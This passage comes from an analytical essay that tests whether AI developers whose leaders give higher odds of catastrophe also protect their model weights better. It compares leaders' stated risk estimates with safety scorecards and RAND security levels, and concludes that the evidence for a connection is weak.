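Secrecy weakens the evidence further. On these figures, 35 of the 50 companies that take the cheap measure have sincere leaders, so an observer who knew that a company had taken it would be 70% confident that its leader was sincere. An observer who knew that the company had skipped it would be 30% confident, but one who was only 75% sure of this should be 40% confident, and one who couldn't tell either way should stay at 50%. Most entries in the table above are uncertain in this way, so an independent audit of the eight measures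 would be more useful to outsiders than another broad rating on RAND's scale.

Achieving a difficult security measure would be much stronger evidence about a leader's sincerity than failing to achieve it. Five of the six companies that reached SL4 would have sincere leaders, so seeing a company reach it would raise the observer's confidence that its leader is sincere from 50% to about 83%.

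## Do developers whose leaders give higher odds of catastrophe protect their weights better?

If fear of catastrophe leads companies to spend on security, the companies whose leaders express the most fear should have the best protection. Comparing developers is a better test than looking at one, because some obstacles to security affect them all. None had the hardware for SL5 in 2024, for example, so that can't explain why one protects its weights better than another.

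An obstacle that all developers face can affect some more than others. A security programme costing $1 billion a year would be a small expense for Google but could bankrupt a start-up. Shared obstacles can also hide differences in belief. If, as Anthropic says, no developer can yet stop the strongest attackers, two companies may have equally good security even if one leader is terrified of catastrophe and the other is only mildly worried.

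### What the leaders have said

People who work on AI risk call a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe "p(doom)". Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that public interest in these numbers rose in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Anderson Cooper of CNN then asked Dario Amodei whether AI could kill all humans, and what percentage he would put on it.

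Amodei had previously given 25% for things going "really, really badly", but this time he declined to name a number. According to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, he said he used to give such probabilities as an easy way to say there was some chance of things going wrong, "but it's not all that high". He mentioned 10% only as an example of a figure that sounds like a roll of the dice. He preferred to say that the chance is very low if the industry takes the right path and higher if it takes the wrong one.

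Two people who agree about the danger can give very different overall odds of catastrophe. Suppose both put the odds at 5% if the industry takes the right path and 45% if it takes the wrong one. Someone who thinks the two paths are equally likely arrives at 25% overall, while someone who is 80% confident that the industry will take the right path arrives at 13%. The gap comes entirely from how much they trust other companies and governments, which has little to do with how well either should guard a dangerous model.

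| Leader | Percentage | Latest wording | What counts as catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25%, reported by Axios in 2026 | September 2026: declined to give a figure; the risk depends on the path taken | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | | September 2026: "we need to pace the frontier" | |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | | September 2026: supported Amodei's proposals for slowing development | |
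| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | | July 2025: superintelligence will raise new safety concerns | |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20%, reported by Axios in 2026 | September 2026: agreed with Amodei on slowing down | AI catastrophe, not defined further |

Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports the replies by Altman and Musk, and NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports Hassabis's support. Altman, Hassabis and Zuckerberg may have given figures in other interviews, so a blank cell does not mean that a leader puts the odds at zero or has never named a figure.

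Ranking the leaders by how worried they are therefore takes some judgement. Amodei ranks first and Musk second by the odds they have given. Altman and Hassabis have both backed a slowdown, so tying them for third is reasonable. Zuckerberg ranks last because he has given fewer warnings and put more weight on the danger of concentrated power.

### Who grades the developers

The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. The institute publishes the index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected company documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts on machine learning and governance then graded nine companies from A to F in six domains. Not every expert graded every domain, and each decided how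 much weight to give the evidence. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domain grades.

The overall grade covers much besides catastrophe, including watermarks on AI-generated images, military contracts, whistleblower protections and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. It does not include spending on weight security, which the institute says it cannot assess because companies rarely disclose it.

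Of the six domains, safety frameworks is the closest to weight security. Reviewers in this domain judge what a company has published about managing severe risks, including how it will contain a dangerous model. One reviewer praised Google DeepMind for matching its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels. But those levels are recommendations, and a company can earn this praise without having reached them.

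SaferAI, a research nonprofit, also rates published frameworks by how well they set out how the developer will identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and called them all weak. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google scored poorly despite some good safety research because its policies contained few firm commitments. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these scores are somewhat dated.

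Two other scorecards rate weight security itself. Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch more or less alone, scoring companies on actions they could take to reduce the risk of catastrophe (Stein-Perlman, 2025). On weight security, he scored whether a company was preparing to protect its weights and code, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, even from the top-priority operations of the most capable hackers, which is roughly SL5. He gave Google DeepMind 5%, Anthropic 3% and the rest zero. When he launched this version, he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

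The fourth scorecard measures whether leading AI companies kept the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded them to make in 2023, one of which was to protect unreleased weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitment on weights into three yes-or-no questions: whether the company had security practices for its weights, whether it had a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limited access to the staff who needed it. Two researchers answered separately, using only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. Across all eight commitments, the two researchers agreed on about three-quarters of their first answers.

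OpenAI and Anthropic each met two of the three conditions on weights, and Google met one. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, met none. Wang and colleagues did not score xAI because it had not signed the commitments. Meta's score counts less against it because the weight security commitment covered only unreleased weights, and Meta was then publishing its leading models.

### Credit for disclosure

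All four scorecards depend mainly on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues admit that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". A company that keeps quiet for security reasons gets the same mark as one that does nothing. If one developer takes six good measures to protect its weights and describes two, while another takes three and describes all three, the second will score higher even though its weights are easier to steal.

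Graders may also mark a company down for admitting weaknesses. Anthropic has published a list of the thieves it does not claim to stop, while xAI asserted in 2025 that its security was good enough against motivated non-state thieves. A grader who counted claims would rate xAI higher. A company can also keep credit for a protection after narrowing it. Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an insider risk programme as part of its security standard. Five months after their cut-off, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from that standard, but it could still have earned the point, because the question was whether a programme existed.

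Agreement between the scorecards is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because they share sources. The Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, and in another domain it used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. An error in either source could also affect the institute's grades.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall and frameworks, July 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Wang and colleagues, conditions on weights met by end of 2024 | Stein-Perlman, weight security, 2025 | Publishes weights near its frontier? |
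|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B- | 35% | 2 of 3 | 3% | No |
| OpenAI | C, C+ | 33% | 2 of 3 | 0% | No; gpt-oss was weaker than its best closed model |
| Google DeepMind | C, C | 20% | 1 of 3 | 5% | No |
| Meta | D+, C- | 22% | 0 of 3 | 0% | Yes; Muse Spark Open |
| xAI | F, D | 18% | | 0% | Only older Groks |

Publishing weights can lower a developer's grade because one of the institute's indicators is whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning. Preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the model. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the French developer Mistral, which publishes its models and came last, objected that the institute's criteria did not suit its approach.

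### Do the two orderings match?

Anthropic ranks first in the institute's framework grades, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These grades are the most recent set that covers all five developers. Anthropic also ranks first by its leaders' stated fears, followed by xAI, then OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied, and Meta last.

If leaders' odds of catastrophe predict how well their companies protect model weights, then in any pair of companies, the one whose leader gives higher odds should have the better grade. The five companies make ten pairs, but one pair can't test this because Altman and Hassabis are tied on odds. Six of the other nine pairs fit the prediction and three don't. All three misfits involve xAI, which has the lowest grade even though Musk gives the second-highest odds. If the five grades were assigned at random, six or more pairs would fit about 32% of the time,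 so the result is little evidence of a connection.

Without xAI, all five remaining usable pairs fit the pattern, but with only four companies, that would happen by chance one time in 12. SaferAI's 2025 scores fit slightly worse than the institute's grades because SaferAI put Meta above Google DeepMind.

Changing a single grade could also reverse the conclusion. If xAI's unconfirmed claim about its security were true, it would be about level with OpenAI and Anthropic. Moving xAI from last to second would make all nine pairs fit, which would happen only one time in 60 with random grades. The comparison would then seem to strongly support the idea that leaders who give higher odds of catastrophe protect their weights better.

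Changing one estimate has the opposite effect. If Amodei now put the chance at 10%, the number he used as an illustration on CNN, and Musk stayed at 20%, the company whose leader gives the highest odds would have the worst grade, and only five of the nine pairs would fit. Random grades would fit at least that many pairs half the time.

### Two closer comparisons

Comparing Anthropic and xAI is more informative than ranking all five developers. Their leaders have given similar odds of catastrophe, 25% at Anthropic and up to 20% at xAI, but the institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of the five and xAI the lowest. Competition and technical difficulty affect both companies, so they cannot explain much of the difference.

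If Musk feared losing control of AI more than theft, he would presumably want a safety team first of all, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful one at xAI. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have safety work that the institute did not see. Still, a company whose leader talks about catastrophe as much as Musk does has good reason to show outsiders its safety work. Most likely, Musk's estimate of the odds has little influence on how xAI spends its money, whether or not he believes it.

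OpenAI and Anthropic are a fairer comparison. Both began as research start-ups, rely heavily on other companies' data centres, and sell access to closed models. The December reviews gave them the same rating, although Amodei had given a high probability of catastrophe and Altman had described the risk only in words. But the rating is coarse, so one company's weights could be much harder to steal than the other's even if both companies were at or just below SL3.

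Coxon, one of the few people who have seen both companies from the inside, wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving AI. Amodei says Coxon also called Anthropic the most responsible company in the industry, but Amodei runs Anthropic and is not a neutral source. Coxon was talking about the speed of development, so his view is only indirect evidence of how well either company protects its weights.

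### Google's inheritance

Google had to defend its search engine, email service and customers' data from intelligence services long before anyone at the company worried that a language model might help to build a weapon. Google DeepMind can use the data centres, chips and security staff that Google already pays for. Stein-Perlman gave it 5% for weight security, his highest score in that category, which may reflect Google's existing security more than Hassabis's opinion of the risk.

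A bigger company is also at a disadvantage because it has more employees who might steal something, as Google found with Linwei Ding. A start-up can more easily restrict its weights to a few people, but it lacks the money and experience to stop a state from stealing them.

Anthropic complicates the comparison further because it sells its models through Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. Some of the protection around its weights therefore comes from companies whose leaders have given no percentage, one of which is a rival in the table. xAI is younger than the others and has recently become part of SpaceX, which may have strengthened its security since the last scorecards. Meta has infrastructure on Google's scale but publishes many of its weights, so its ability to protect weights is hard to judge.

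Five companies are far too few to separate the effect of a leader's fear from the effects of size, age, wealth and openness. If xAI's security is as poor as its grades, though, then a leader's high estimate of the odds of catastrophe does not guarantee good protection. Adding more companies would help only a little while the security scores mostly measure disclosure.

### Has security risen with the warnings?

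Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its history and parent company mostly stay the same. Anthropic has the best record for this comparison. In January, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI would give humanity "almost unimaginable power", but he also warned against "doomerism" and blamed sensational voices for an inevitable backlash. By September his tone had sharpened, and he told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) that "we need to slow down".

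Anthropic's security improved between the two statements, mainly through the drive that began in April. However, the company had dropped its promise to pause in February, and it postponed research on isolated networks in May. The improvement could also have happened without any change in Amodei's odds of catastrophe, because Mythos was a more dangerous model and a more attractive one to steal, which gave him reason to issue stronger warnings and Anthropic reason to improve its security. The only figure he has given is 25%, in the first statement, so the two statements don't show that his odds rose.

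OpenAI tightened its security after DeepSeek's success and again after the attack on Hugging Face, both times before Altman endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace. This order suggests that those events influenced OpenAI's security decisions more than Altman's public worries did.

The scorecards give a different impression of xAI and Meta. In the institute's 2024 edition, Anthropic got a C, everyone else got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A year later xAI was fourth and Meta sixth, in the order that Fortune (2025) lists. By July 2026 Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. Judged by these grades, Meta, which had the milder warnings, was improving, while xAI, whose leader spoke of a 20% risk, was getting worse.

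Little of that movement concerns weight security. Reviewers marked xAI down partly because Grok had produced sexual images of children and had been used to undress people in photographs, and xAI also stopped answering the survey. The institute added two indicators, a ninth company and a new reviewer since the previous edition, so a small change in rank may mean nothing.

The institute's clearest finding over time, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute notes that in the same months Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. Each wanted others to stop at the same time rather than offering to stop first. This fits the competitive explanation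 for weak security, but a leader who wanted credit for concern without giving anything up would also take this position.

Outsiders could properly compare leaders' warnings with their companies' weight security if the same reviewers rated the same companies on RAND's scale every year and published the dates and scope of their reviews. Those ratings would not depend on the companies' own publicity.
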